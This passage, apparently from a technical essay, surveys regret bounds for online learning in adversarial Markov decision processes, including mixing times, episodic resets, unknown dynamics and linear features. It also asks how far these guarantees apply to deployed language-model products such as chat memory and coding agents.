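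The expert algorithm in a state has regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$ when losses lie between 0 and 1, and at most $3\tau\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$ when they have a range of $3\tau$. Treating every policy as an expert would give a bound of $\sqrt{T|S|\ln|A|}$ at this point in the proof, which is smaller when $|S|$ is less than $9\tau^2$, but that algorithm is infeasible to run even on ten files.

### Why the policy must change slowly

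So far the learner has paid $L_t(\pi_t)$ at each step, as if the long-run average of its current policy applied at once. In reality it acts in a state that its earlier policies led to. The proof deals with this by splitting the regret against $\pi$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\ell_t(s_t,a_t)-\sum_t L_t(\pi_t)}_{\text{learner's lag}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_t L_t(\pi_t)-\sum_t L_t(\pi)}_{\text{regret in long-run averages}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_t L_t(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\sum_t\ell_t(s_t^\pi,a_t^\pi)}_{\text{comparator's start}}$$

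The lemma bounds the regret measured in long-run averages. The comparator never changes its policy, so it approaches its stationary distribution only once, and this initial phase adds at most about $2\tau$ to the regret.

The learner's lag is the hard part because the stationary distribution moves whenever the policy changes. Suppose that successive policies differ by at most $c$ in every state. Switching from one to the next then changes the distribution of the next state by at most $c$. But the change keeps acting at later steps, and Neu and colleagues show that it moves the stationary distribution by up to $(\tau+1)c$. Meanwhile, the actual distribution closes only about $1/\tau$ of its distance from the stationary one per step, so that distance can settle at around $(\tau+1)^2c$.

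Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the policy changes by at most $\sqrt{\ln|A|/t}$ at step $t$. The distance is then about $2\tau^2\sqrt{\ln|A|/t}$, and summing over $T$ steps gives $4\tau^2\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$.

### The final bound and its corrections

Putting the parts together and dividing by $T$, Even-Dar and colleagues state the following bound on the average regret:

$$\frac{R_T}{T}\;\le\;4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|}{T}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{3\tau\ln|A|}{T}}\;+\;\frac{4\tau}{T}.$$

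The middle term is too small. It rests on the assumption that an expert algorithm can achieve a regret of $\sqrt{MT\ln|A|}$ when its losses range from 0 to $M$. This fails when a fair coin toss determines at each step which of two actions loses $M$ and which loses 0. No learner can predict the coin, so the expected regret is about $0.4M\sqrt{T}$. For $M=100$ this is $40\sqrt{T}$, but the assumed bound is only about $8\sqrt{T}$. Dividing the losses by $M$, applying the ordinary bound and multiplying back gives $M\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$, so the middle term should be $3\tau\sqrt{\ln|A|/T}$. An earlier version of the paper by Even-Dar and colleagues gives the term in this form. The correction hardly affects the total, because the leading term is still larger by a factor of $4\tau/3$.

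Neu and colleagues found further mistakes in the 2009 proof. $Q$ can be negative, which widens its range. The values of $Q$ also grow with $\tau$, and since the updates are proportional to $Q$, the policy can change faster than the proof assumes. Their repaired version bounds the total regret by

$$4\tau+2+\frac{\ln|A|}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}(2\tau+3)(2\tau^2+6\tau+5).$$

The formula shows the trade-off in choosing $\eta$. A low learning rate makes the learner slow to find good actions, and a high one makes it change its policy faster than the states can follow. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound becomes

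$$R_T\;\le\;4(\tau+1)+\sqrt{2T(2\tau+3)(2\tau^2+6\tau+5)\ln|A|}.$$

For large $\tau$ this is about $2\tau^{3/2}\sqrt{2T\ln|A|}$, so the repair improved the bound as well, from $\tau^2$ to $\tau^{3/2}$.

Rivera Cardoso and colleagues reduced the dependence further with a different algorithm, which directly chooses the long-run share of time to spend on each action in each state and penalises sudden changes in that choice. Their regret bound grows like $\sqrt{\tau T(\ln|S|+\ln|A|)}\,\ln T$, so it depends on the number of states again, but only logarithmically. Their algorithm also needs known dynamics, full information and mixing under every policy.

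### One bad policy is enough to prevent mixing

The definition of $\tau$ covers every policy, including those that no sensible agent would follow. In the Clean/Tangled example with any $p$ above 0 and no resets, the repository never leaves its starting state under the policy "careful when Clean, hasty when Tangled", so no finite $\tau$ exists. The theorem therefore does not apply, even though "always careful" repairs a Tangled repository in ten tasks on average when $p=0.1$.

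The example violates the *unichain condition*, which requires that under every policy the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Mixing, in the sense of a finite $\tau$, is a stronger requirement, as *Relax but stay in control* (2013) points out. Even-Dar and colleagues assume the unichain condition and take a finite $\tau$ to follow from it. But if $p=1$ and the policy is "hasty when Clean, careful when Tangled", the repository alternates between the two states forever. The two states form a single group, and the policy spends half its time in each, but the starting state still determines where the repository will be after 1,000 tasks. Neu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm would also work under the weaker unichain condition, with a larger regret. The mixing condition remained in use, and *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022)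 describes it as standard.

Tsitsiklis (2006), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proved that deciding whether the unichain condition fails is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient test that works for every process. Mixing in one step is easier to check. Neu and colleagues give the formula

$$e^{-1/\tau}\;=\;\max_{\pi}\,\max_{s,s'}\Big[1-\sum_{y}\min\{P_\pi(y\mid s),\,P_\pi(y\mid s')\}\Big],$$

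in which the sum measures how much the possible next states of $s$ and $s'$ overlap. A policy chooses its action in each state separately, so it is enough to compare all pairs of different states, with every choice of action in each. For any two situations, whatever the agent does in them, there must be a next situation that both can lead to.

A workspace without resets easily fails this test. If each edit changes one of ten files, a repository with ten good files and one with ten bad files have no next state in common.

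Now add a reset to the Clean/Tangled example. After each task, whatever the agent did, someone restores a Clean copy with probability $r=0.02$, and otherwise everything happens as before. Under "careful when Clean, hasty when Tangled", a Clean repository leads to Clean with certainty and a Tangled one leads to Clean with probability 0.02. The overlap is 0.02, and no policy has less. Therefore

$$e^{-1/\tau}=0.98\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tau=\frac{-1}{\ln 0.98}\approx49.5.$$

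This result does not depend on $p$. It also does not depend on the number of states, because a random reset of this kind gives any two states an overlap of at least $r$. In the ten-file repository, $\tau$ would also be 49.5, and in general $\tau$ is at most about $1/r$.

Papers define the mixing time differently, so their numbers aren't interchangeable. Ortner counts the steps the slowest policy takes to bring the probability of every set of states within 1/4 of its long-run value. In the example, that takes 69 steps.

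### How many steps before the bound is useful?

Suppose we want the leading term of the 2009 bound to be at most 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible loss per step. Then

$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|}{T}}\le0.1\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad T\ge1600\,\tau^4\ln|A|.$$

With $\tau\approx49.5$ and two actions, $T$ must be at least 6.7 billion. Doubling $\tau$ multiplies this minimum by 16, while going from two actions to 1,000 multiplies it by only about 10. The corrected bound of Neu and colleagues still needs 74 million steps.

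| Chance of a reset after each task | $\tau$ | Steps needed, 2009 bound | Steps needed, corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 9 million | 740,000 |
| 0.02 | 49.5 | 6.7 billion | 74 million |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 109 billion | 570 million |

The bound of Rivera Cardoso and colleagues has an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the bound would give about 33 million steps in the example. The improvement is modest here because the factor $\ln T$ offsets much of the gain from the smaller power of $\tau$.

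These are all upper bounds on the regret, so a large number of steps means that the theorem guarantees nothing useful before then. The learner may do well much earlier. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues note that the known lower bound, from the problem with a single state, is only of order $\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$. A regret of exactly that size would average 0.1 per step after 69 steps. These results leave open how many steps, between 69 and 74 million, the learner needs to reach that average.

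A simple case shows how much regret the small learning rate can add. If there are no extra losses, "always careful" has zero loss from a Clean start. By the performance-difference lemma, the regret of MDP-E then equals the regret of the copy in the Clean state, which reaches about $(\ln2)/\eta$ by the time the copy has settled on careful edits. The learning rate that gives the corrected bound for 74 million steps is about $1.9\times10^{-7}$, and with it the agent's actual regret is about 3.7 million, or 0.05 per task. With $\eta=0.01$, the total would be about 70, and the average would fall below 0.1 after roughly 700 tasks. But for $\eta=0.01$ the corrected bound allows a regret of more than 2,000 per step, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem requires the tiny learning rate because it must cover every sequence of losses and every process with the same $\tau$.

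Even-Dar and colleagues remark that their bound depends only on the mixing times of the policies the learner uses. In the repository, a careful edit in the Tangled state never has a higher $Q$ than a hasty one, however the adversary sets the extra costs. MDP-E starts with equal probabilities, so its probability of making a hasty edit there never rises above one half, and it never comes close to the policy that gets stuck. Its policies have a mixing time of at most 14, and with that value the corrected bound needs about 2 million steps instead of 74 million. Even without any resets, their mixing time would be at most 19.5. Neu and colleagues agree that such a refinement is possible but doubt that it helps in the worst case. It also requires someone to work out in advance which policies the learner will use, which was easy with two states but would be much harder for a language model.

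### Mixing and low stakes

$Q$ closely resembles $U_t$ in Christiano's low-stakes argument, but the two are defined under different assumptions about what happens after the decision. *Low stakes alignment* defines $U_t$ under the assumption that decisions are aligned from then on, in the world as it really develops. $Q_t$ is defined under the assumption that the learner keeps its present policy and the losses stay as they are now, so a learner that knows the dynamics can compute it.

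MDP-E's proof evaluates the learner's $Q$ in the comparator's states. Christiano evaluates the comparator's $Q$ in the learner's states, which is also correct because the performance-difference lemma still holds when the two policies are exchanged. If the learner is always hasty and the comparator always careful, all the learner's states are Tangled, where a hasty edit delays the repair by one task, and the difference is again 1. In practice, MDP-E can compute its training signal but must see losses in states it never reaches. Christiano's learner needs training only on the situations it meets, but its signal depends on how an aligned successor would fare from there.

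Fast mixing limits the stakes. Compare two actions in the same state, followed by the same policies. Their immediate losses differ by at most 1. At the next step the expected losses can also differ by at most 1, and from then on mixing shrinks the limit by a factor of $e^{-1/\tau}$ per step. One decision can therefore change the total loss by at most

$$1+\frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\tau}}\;\le\;\tau+2.$$

For $\tau\approx49.5$ the left-hand side is 51. So Christiano's $\rho$, the most loss that one decision can cause, is at most of order $\tau$, and the stakes are low if $\tau$ is small compared with the length of the deployment.

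This requires that later losses not depend on the action. Resetting the files does not meet that condition if the action has lastingly changed the user's attitude. The losses must also be scaled so that 1 represents the worst thing that can happen in a single step. If that is deleting a company's data, and a useless answer is a million times less bad, then a useless answer has a loss of 0.000001, and an average regret of 0.1 is equivalent to 100,000 useless answers per step.

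Stakes can also be low when the process never mixes. For example, the repository without resets has no finite $\tau$, but its $\rho$ is only 10 when $p=0.1$. With the reset, $\tau$ is 49.5 and $\rho$ is about 8.3.

Research on processes with fixed losses has made the same distinction using the *bias span*, which is the most that the choice of starting state can change total expected loss if the learner then acts optimally. In the repository without resets it is 10, the expected extra loss from starting out Tangled. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) shows that the bias span is at most three times the mixing time under Ortner's definition. But the mixing time can be arbitrarily larger than the bias span, as *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) notes. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning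 for Average Reward MDP* (2022) uses a process that moves around a ring of states to show that the mixing time can also be arbitrarily larger than the time needed to travel between any two states. If the process always moves to the next state, the mixing time is infinite, and a slight modification makes it finite but arbitrarily large.

If the losses are fixed, the bias span determines how hard the problem is. The lower bound on regret grows like $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$ times the square root of the bias span, and *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) reports that several algorithms match it once $T$ is large enough. These algorithms must learn the dynamics as they go, but they can handle a process that mixes slowly or not at all, as long as a good policy can recover from bad states with moderate extra loss.

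## Can a learner manage without knowing the dynamics if sessions reset?

If the dynamics stay fixed and every session starts from the same state, a learner can estimate the dynamics as it goes and still keep its regret to the order of $\sqrt K$ over $K$ sessions, even if it sees only the losses of its own actions. The proofs need no mixing condition. However, the bounds grow with the number of states, which is so large for text that they guarantee nothing. Newer algorithms represent each state by a short list of features, but their proofs rely on an assumption that the closest candidates for text don't satisfy, and someone has to supply the features.

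### Why a reset can replace mixing

MDP-E had to change its policy slowly because it always acted in states that its earlier policies had led to. In an episodic process, each session begins from the common starting state, and the learner chooses a policy $\pi_k$ before session $k$ and follows it to the end. The learner's expected loss in session $k$ is therefore exactly the expected loss of $\pi_k$ from that starting state. Earlier policies cause no lag that needs to be bounded, so the learner may change its policy by any amount between sessions.

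Because damage can't outlast its session, the proofs also cover the Clean/Tangled repository with $p=0$, including the policy "careful when Clean, hasty when Tangled", under which the continuing process had no finite mixing time.

Papers on this setting usually make the step number part of the state, so the states fall into layers, one for each step. For example, "Clean at task 3" and "Clean at task 4" are different states. The adversary sets the whole table of losses before each session, but the layers still allow the loss to differ from task to task. They also allow the comparator to behave differently early and late in a session. With sessions of $H=50$ tasks, there are 99 states in which the agent acts (the repository is always Clean on the first task) and one for the end of the session. From here on, $|S|$ counts the states in all layers, so $|S|=100$.

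### Occupancy measures make the loss linear

The *occupancy measure* $q^\pi(s,a)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the probability that a session under $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and the learner then takes action $a$. For example, suppose $p=0.1$ and the agent chooses between careful and hasty edits with equal probability on every task. The repository is Clean with probability 1 on the first task, 0.5 on the second and 0.275 on the third. Each action in "Clean at task 3" therefore has an occupancy of 0.1375.

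The expected loss of a session is the sum of the losses, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of session }k\text{ under }\pi\big]\;=\;\sum_{s,a}q^\pi(s,a)\,\ell_k(s,a).$$

Without extra costs, the agent with the coin loses $0+0.5+0.725=1.225$ over three tasks.

The formula is linear in $q$, but the loss is not linear in the action probabilities. If $p=0$ and the agent is careful with probability $x$ on the first task and $y$ on the second, the repository is still Clean on the third with probability $xy$. This product isn't convex, so the standard proofs for gradient methods don't cover it. The occupancy measure $q$ contains the product as one of its entries.

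A set of numbers $q(s,a)\ge0$ is a valid occupancy measure if the probabilities in the first layer add up to 1 and, in every later state, what flows in equals what flows out:

$$\sum_a q(s,a)\;=\;\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a').$$

These constraints are linear too, so the valid measures form a convex set, $\Delta$. Any $q$ in $\Delta$ defines a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q(s,a)/\sum_b q(s,b)$. The learner can therefore choose a point in a fixed convex set before each session and incur a linear loss, which is a standard problem in online optimisation. The dynamics affect this problem only by determining $\Delta$.

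### O-REPS and its constants

Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, built an algorithm called O-REPS on this idea in 2013. It assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. After session $k$, the learner chooses

$$q_{k+1}\;=\;\arg\min_{q\in\Delta}\Big\{\eta\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,\ell_k(s,a)+D(q\,\|\,q_k)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $q$ is from the previous choice. In practice the learner first multiplies each $q_k(s,a)$ by $e^{-\eta\ell_k(s,a)}$, as an expert algorithm would. The results usually violate the flow constraints, so it then finds the nearest point in $\Delta$, which takes a convex minimisation with one variable per state.

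The proof has two terms. For any comparator $q^*$,

$$R_K\;\le\;\frac{D(q^*\,\|\,q_1)}{\eta}+\eta HK.$$

The first term is the distance from the starting point to the comparator. The second is the cost of reacting to each session's losses, of which there are $H$, none larger than 1. Zimin and Neu bound the distance by $H\ln(|S||A|/H)$, and the best choice of $\eta$ then gives

$$R_K\;\le\;2H\sqrt{K\ln\frac{|S||A|}{H}}.$$

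The proof's bound on the distance holds only if $q_1$ has the greatest entropy of all the measures in $\Delta$, but O-REPS starts from the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. In Clean/Tangled with $p=0.1$, an agent following this policy spends most of a session in Tangled. Its distance from "always careful" is about 148, while the bound is only 69. The bound is correct as stated if the learner starts from the measure with the greatest entropy instead.

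With bandit feedback, the learner doesn't know the full table $\ell_k$ and has to estimate it. Zimin and Neu divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it, $q_k(s,a)$, and set all other entries to zero. If a session reaches some state and action with probability 0.01, the estimate is 100 times the loss when it does and zero otherwise, so it is correct on average. This makes the signal noisier, and the bound becomes $2\sqrt{H|S||A|K\ln(|S||A|/H)}$. O-REPS doesn't need the assumption, made in earlier work, that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. That assumption fails in the repository because "always careful" never reaches a Tangled file.

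For the repository, $\ln(|S||A|/H)=\ln4\approx1.39$. The full-information bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per task after 555 sessions, or about 28,000 tasks. The bound for bandit feedback guarantees the same after 2,218 sessions, or about 111,000 tasks. The corrected bound for MDP-E required 74 million tasks when resets came at random, once every 50 tasks on average.

Most of this gap comes from the proofs, not from the difficulty of the two problems. Over $T=KH$ steps, the O-REPS bound is $2\sqrt{HT\ln(|S||A|/H)}$. It has $H$ under the square root, while the corrected bound for MDP-E has roughly $\tau^3$ there. Zimin and Neu remark that their analysis, combined with that of Even-Dar and colleagues, would give regret of order $\sqrt{\tau T}$ in the continuing case under the same assumptions. If that bound had the same constant and logarithm as the episodic one, the repository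 with random resets would need about 27,000 tasks. A gap also appears when both methods are applied to sessions. According to Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, the method of Even-Dar and colleagues then has a bound of order $H^2\sqrt K$, which is worse than O-REPS by a factor of $H$.

Resets relax the theorem's conditions, so it can cover irreparable damage within a session and policies that never mix.

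### Learning the dynamics along the way

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner doesn't know $\Delta$. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, replace it with a larger set that they build from data:

1. The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state, $N(s,a)$, and which states followed.
2. It uses the observed frequencies as an estimate of the dynamics. It treats as plausible all dynamics whose probabilities after $(s,a)$ differ from the estimate by at most $\varepsilon(s,a)$ in total.
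3. It applies the O-REPS update to every occupancy measure that is possible under some plausible dynamics.

The tolerance is

$$\varepsilon(s,a)\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,|S_{\text{next}}|\,\ln(K|S||A|/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}},$$

where $|S_{\text{next}}|$ is the number of states in the next layer and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. For the repository, with $K=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, a thousand attempted repairs at the same point in the session pin down $p$ to within about 0.14.

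The third step is optimistic because the learner can plan with the most favorable plausible dynamics. If it has rarely tried a repair at task 10, it can plan as if repairs there always work. Either this is roughly true, or the learner tries the repair, fails, and collects data that correct the mistake. The regret therefore splits into an estimation error, which shrinks as the counts grow, and the ordinary regret of O-REPS.

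Rosenberg and Mansour prove a regret bound of $25H|S|\sqrt{|A|K\ln K}$ with full information about the losses. With these constants, the repository would need about 30 billion sessions to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1, compared with 555 when the agent knows $p$.

Very little of that is due to the problem itself, since $p$ is a single number. If the agent pooled its attempted repairs, 900 attempts would be enough to estimate $p$ with a standard error of 0.01. The algorithm can't do this because it treats "Tangled at task 10" and "Tangled at task 11" as unrelated states and learns about each separately.

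Bandit feedback adds another difficulty because the loss estimates of O-REPS divide by the probability of reaching a state, which depends on the unknown dynamics. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) instead divides by the largest probability that any plausible dynamics would allow, plus a small constant. The estimates are then too low, especially for states the learner knows little about, which leads the learner to explore those states. The paper also narrows the set of plausible dynamics by limiting the error for each possible next state separately. With the older, looser set, its proof would give a bound that grows with $|S|^2$ instead of $|S|$.

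Their regret is of order $H|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$, the same as with full information, while the known lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{|S||A|K}$. Jin and colleagues left this gap of a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$ as an open problem. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) closed it by estimating the probabilities from later sessions instead of earlier ones.

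After session $k$ reaches a certain state and action, the learner counts the sessions until it reaches them again. If its policy stayed the same, the average count would be one over the probability of reaching them, which is the number it needs. Because the policy keeps changing, the learner accepts each later session at random, with a probability proportional to the session's likelihood under the old policy divided by its likelihood under the new one. The transition probabilities cancel out in this ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. Meanwhile, it keeps updating its policy, treating the feedback from session $k$ as delayed.

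With full information, Schlisselberg and colleagues reached the same dependence on $|S|$ and a better one on $H$. They showed how to convert an algorithm for known dynamics into one for unknown dynamics if the policy at each step depends only on information about later steps, as it does when a learner plans backwards from the end of the session.

The table gives the orders of growth without logarithms, with $S$ and $A$ for the numbers of states and actions.

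| Dynamics | Feedback | Regret grows like | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Full | $H\sqrt{K}$ | Zimin and Neu |
| Known | Bandit | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | Zimin and Neu |
| Unknown | Full | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | Rosenberg and Mansour |
| Unknown | Full | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | Schlisselberg and colleagues |
| Unknown | Bandit | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | Jin and colleagues |
| Unknown | Bandit | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ | Kulkarni and colleagues |

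The new bandit bound is smaller than the bound of Jin and colleagues only if $|S|$ exceeds $H^3$, ignoring constants. For sessions of 50 tasks, that means more than 125,000 states, whereas the repository has two. The new full-information bound is at least as good as the earlier one for every problem size, but for the repository it is smaller only by a factor of about 1.4.

### Why the bounds are empty for text

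The lower bound shows how much the number of states matters. The loss in a session is at most $H$, so a regret bound of $H\sqrt{|S||A|K}$ is uninformative until $K$ exceeds $|S||A|$. The repository with ten files has about 50,000 states over 50 tasks. With two actions and a hidden constant of 1, the bound becomes informative after 100,000 sessions and guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per step after 10 million.

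The problem is much worse for text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the usual description of a language model as a decision process. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), the state is the text so far, and the dynamics append the token to the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5000}$ combinations of state and action, which is more than the number of sessions any deployment will have. Better proofs alone can't solve this because, by the lower bound, there is some process of that size on which every algorithm has regret of this order.

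While a model writes a single answer, the dynamics are known, since appending a token always has the same result. With full information, the regret bound depends on the number of states only through a logarithm. For a fixed prompt, the O-REPS bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per token after 4.6 million answers, which a popular product could reach. But the learner would have to see the loss of every possible text of 1,000 tokens after each answer and store a number for every state. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in practice developers estimate such quantities from samples because they can't enumerate the states.

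In a conversation or an agent task, the unknown part of the dynamics is the response to the model's turn, such as the user's reply or a program's output. The state here is again a whole text, and the bounds for unknown dynamics apply.

### Features instead of states

The worst case assumes that experience in one state reveals nothing about any other. Real texts aren't like that, and a model that has seen a thousand complaints about late parcels has a fair idea of how the next customer will react. *Linear Markov decision processes* are the most studied way to build this into the theory. They assume a known list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, for each state and action, such that

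$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_k(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\zeta_k .$$

The vectors $\psi(s')$ and $\zeta_k$ are unknown, and $\zeta_k$ may also differ between steps of a session. In the simplest case, the features $\phi(s,a)$ are the probabilities that the action leads to each of $d$ kinds of outcome, and each kind has its own fixed distribution over next states. The number of states can be infinite, because the learner has to estimate only $d$-dimensional quantities. The long-run value $Q$ of every policy is therefore also linear in $\phi$.

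The first bound of this kind for adversarial losses, unknown dynamics and bandit feedback was of order $K^{14/15}$. Small differences in the exponent greatly change how many times more sessions a learner needs to reduce its guaranteed average regret by a factor of ten, as the table shows.

| Year | Regret grows like | Sessions needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $K^{14/15}$ | $10^{15}$ times as many |
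| 2023 | $K^{8/9}$ | $10^{9}$ times as many |
| 2023 | $K^{6/7}$ | $10^{7}$ times as many |
| 2024 | $K^{3/4}$ | 10,000 times as many |
| 2026 | $K^{1/2}$ | 100 times as many |

These rates are for algorithms that run in a feasible time. A rate of $\sqrt K$ was already possible in 2024, but only with an algorithm that treats each of exponentially many policies as a separate option.

*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, October 2026) removed this obstacle. The algorithm represents each policy by the average features it produces. These averages play the role of the occupancy measure, and the expected loss is linear in them. The learner doesn't know which averages are achievable, so it starts with a set that is certain to contain them all. Before each session, it picks points in this set and, for each one, tries to find a mixture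 of policies whose average features come close to it. If the learner finds from the data that a point is out of reach, it removes that part of the set and tries again. The method works even if the learner sees only the total loss of each session.

Kulkarni and colleagues used the same technique of learning from later sessions and also obtained a rate of $\sqrt K$ for linear processes. Their regret is of order $d^3H^4\sqrt K$, compared with $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$ for Liu and colleagues.

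Both results settle the dependence on $K$, but the other factors are very large. Clean/Tangled fits the linear model with $d=4$, one feature for each combination of condition and action. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound of Kulkarni and colleagues guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after $6.4\times10^{15}$ sessions of 50 tasks. That is 200,000 times as many sessions as Rosenberg and Mansour's tabular bound requires, although their learner has the advantage of full information. Linear features help when there are too many states to count, but any useful description of a conversation would surely need more than four features.

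### Is there a feature map for language?

The nearest thing to one comes from measurements of language models. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables with a row for each opening text and a column for each possible continuation. They derived the entries from the log probabilities that a model gives the continuations. In a wide range of models, the tables were close to low rank, which means that a short vector for each opening text is enough to reconstruct them approximately. They could even generate sensible continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts.

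This is encouraging, but it falls short of a linear Markov decision process in three ways.

The first is mathematical. The low-rank structure makes the probability of a continuation $f$ after a text $h$ proportional to $e^{\phi(h)\cdot\psi(f)}$, but the theorems require the probability to equal $\phi(h)\cdot\psi(f)$. Exponentiating each entry of a low-rank table generally doesn't give a low-rank table, so putting the probabilities in the required form could take enormously more features.

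The approximation error also shrinks slowly as features are added, while the linear theorems assume there is none. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), tested a model with about a billion parameters on texts of up to 20 tokens. With $d$ features, the average error fell roughly like $d^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many features.

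Finally, the measurements are of text that the model writes. How a deployed assistant's own tokens extend the text is already known, but the learner has to predict how users and tools respond. A model trained to imitate users might have similar structure, but imitating users accurately would already solve much of the problem of unknown dynamics.

Some theory for language models avoids the question by assuming structure in the policy rather than in the states. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) assumes that the best policy has a simple form in known features. This suits writing a single answer, where the dynamics are known, but little of it applies to a long exchange in which the learner has to learn the other side's behaviour.

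### Which products reset?

The episodic theorems apply to a product only if nothing the learner has changed in its environment carries over from one session to the next, including notes it has written for itself. The learner's parameters can carry over, since otherwise it couldn't improve.

The offline datacentre in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues comes close to this ideal, because the developers restore it after every run. A program that calls a language model can also come close. Anthropic's API, for example, does not keep the conversation between calls, so the program sends the whole history each time to continue a conversation and can leave it out to start afresh.

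Consumer products have been moving away from sessions that fully reset. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with an empty conversation but reads a file of standing instructions, which it can edit if the user allows it. In both cases, what the model does in one session can affect the starting state of a later one.

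| Arrangement | What resets | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chats without memory | The conversation | The user's opinions, and whatever the user did with the answers |
| Chats with memory | The visible conversation | Notes and past chats that the model draws on |
| Coding agent in a fresh sandbox | The sandbox | Edits that the user accepts into the main repository |
| Agent in a persistent workspace | Nothing, or only the conversation | Files, tests, notes and running programs |

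A sandbox is only a partial reset. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, each task ran in a separate sandbox with a copy of the user's repository. If the user accepts the edits, the next copy contains them, so a repository left Tangled by one task is still Tangled when the next begins. The deployment is then one long session, with $K=1$. For Clean/Tangled, the O-REPS bound would be about $2.4H$, more than the largest possible loss.

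Even when chats are separate, users can carry effects from one to the next. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) models a service that treats each user as one episode and protects each user's data from the others. The regret grows like $K^{3/4}$, as it does for the comparable algorithm without privacy, because the protection adds only terms that grow more slowly. Later users' preferences can depend on what the system has already released. But the regret is computed from the preferences that actually arose, so it doesn't count the harm if early outputs make later users harder to please, as in the earlier example of the user who became permanently stricter.

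If a reset is only nominal, the loss can also omit damage that lasts beyond the session. In the repository, the harm from a hasty edit appears only on the next task. Suppose that a careful edit has a loss of 0.2 and a session has 50 tasks. The best fixed policy is then careful on the first 49 tasks and hasty on the last, because the harm from the last edit would appear only after the session ends. This is harmless if the files are thrown away, but if the user keeps them, a learner with low regret will hand over a Tangled repository at the end of nearly every session. Developers can correct this by adding the future loss caused by the final state to the last task's loss, but they first have to work out that future loss. With $p=0.1$, it would be about 10 for a Tangled repository, fifty times the loss from the careful edit that would have avoided it.

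## What if users, tools and opponents change how they respond?

Every bound so far assumes fixed dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same chance of leading to each next state. But during deployment, a website's layout may change, users may pick up new habits, and attackers may revise their methods.

If the learner learns afterwards how every action would have turned out, its regret can still be of order $\sqrt T$. If it sees only the consequences of its own actions, the worst-case regret grows exponentially with the length of a session. Brief disturbances add little regret, but lasting drift can add a constant amount per step. No algorithm has a general guarantee against an opponent that reacts to the learner and never forgets, and attackers who adapt fit none of the favourable cases. Studies of real users suggest that their behaviour as a group is fairly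 regular, but the studies are too short to show that it stays the same for as long as the bounds require.

### Why changing dynamics break the earlier proofs

Before each session, O-REPS chooses an occupancy measure from a set that is fixed only because the dynamics are fixed. Suppose the chance of a successful repair in the Clean/Tangled repository is $p_k$ in session $k$, and an agent chooses between careful and hasty edits with equal probability. The repository is then Clean on the third task with probability $0.25+0.25\,p_k$, which is 0.275 if $p_k=0.1$ and 0.475 if $p_k=0.9$. The same policy therefore has different occupancy measures in the two sessions.

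*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) points out that changing responses complicate the comparison between the learner and the comparator, because the comparator's occupancy measure and the set from which the learner can choose both change from session to session.

MDP-E, which runs an expert algorithm in every state, has a similar problem. Its proof weights the regret in each state by how often the comparator visits that state, and it works only if these weights stay constant. Suppose the algorithm in the Tangled state does worse than the comparator by 1 in odd weeks and better by 1 in even weeks, so its regret is zero overall. If the dynamics take the comparator to Tangled only in odd weeks, only those weeks count, and the learner's regret keeps growing.

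### If the learner sees the new dynamics afterwards

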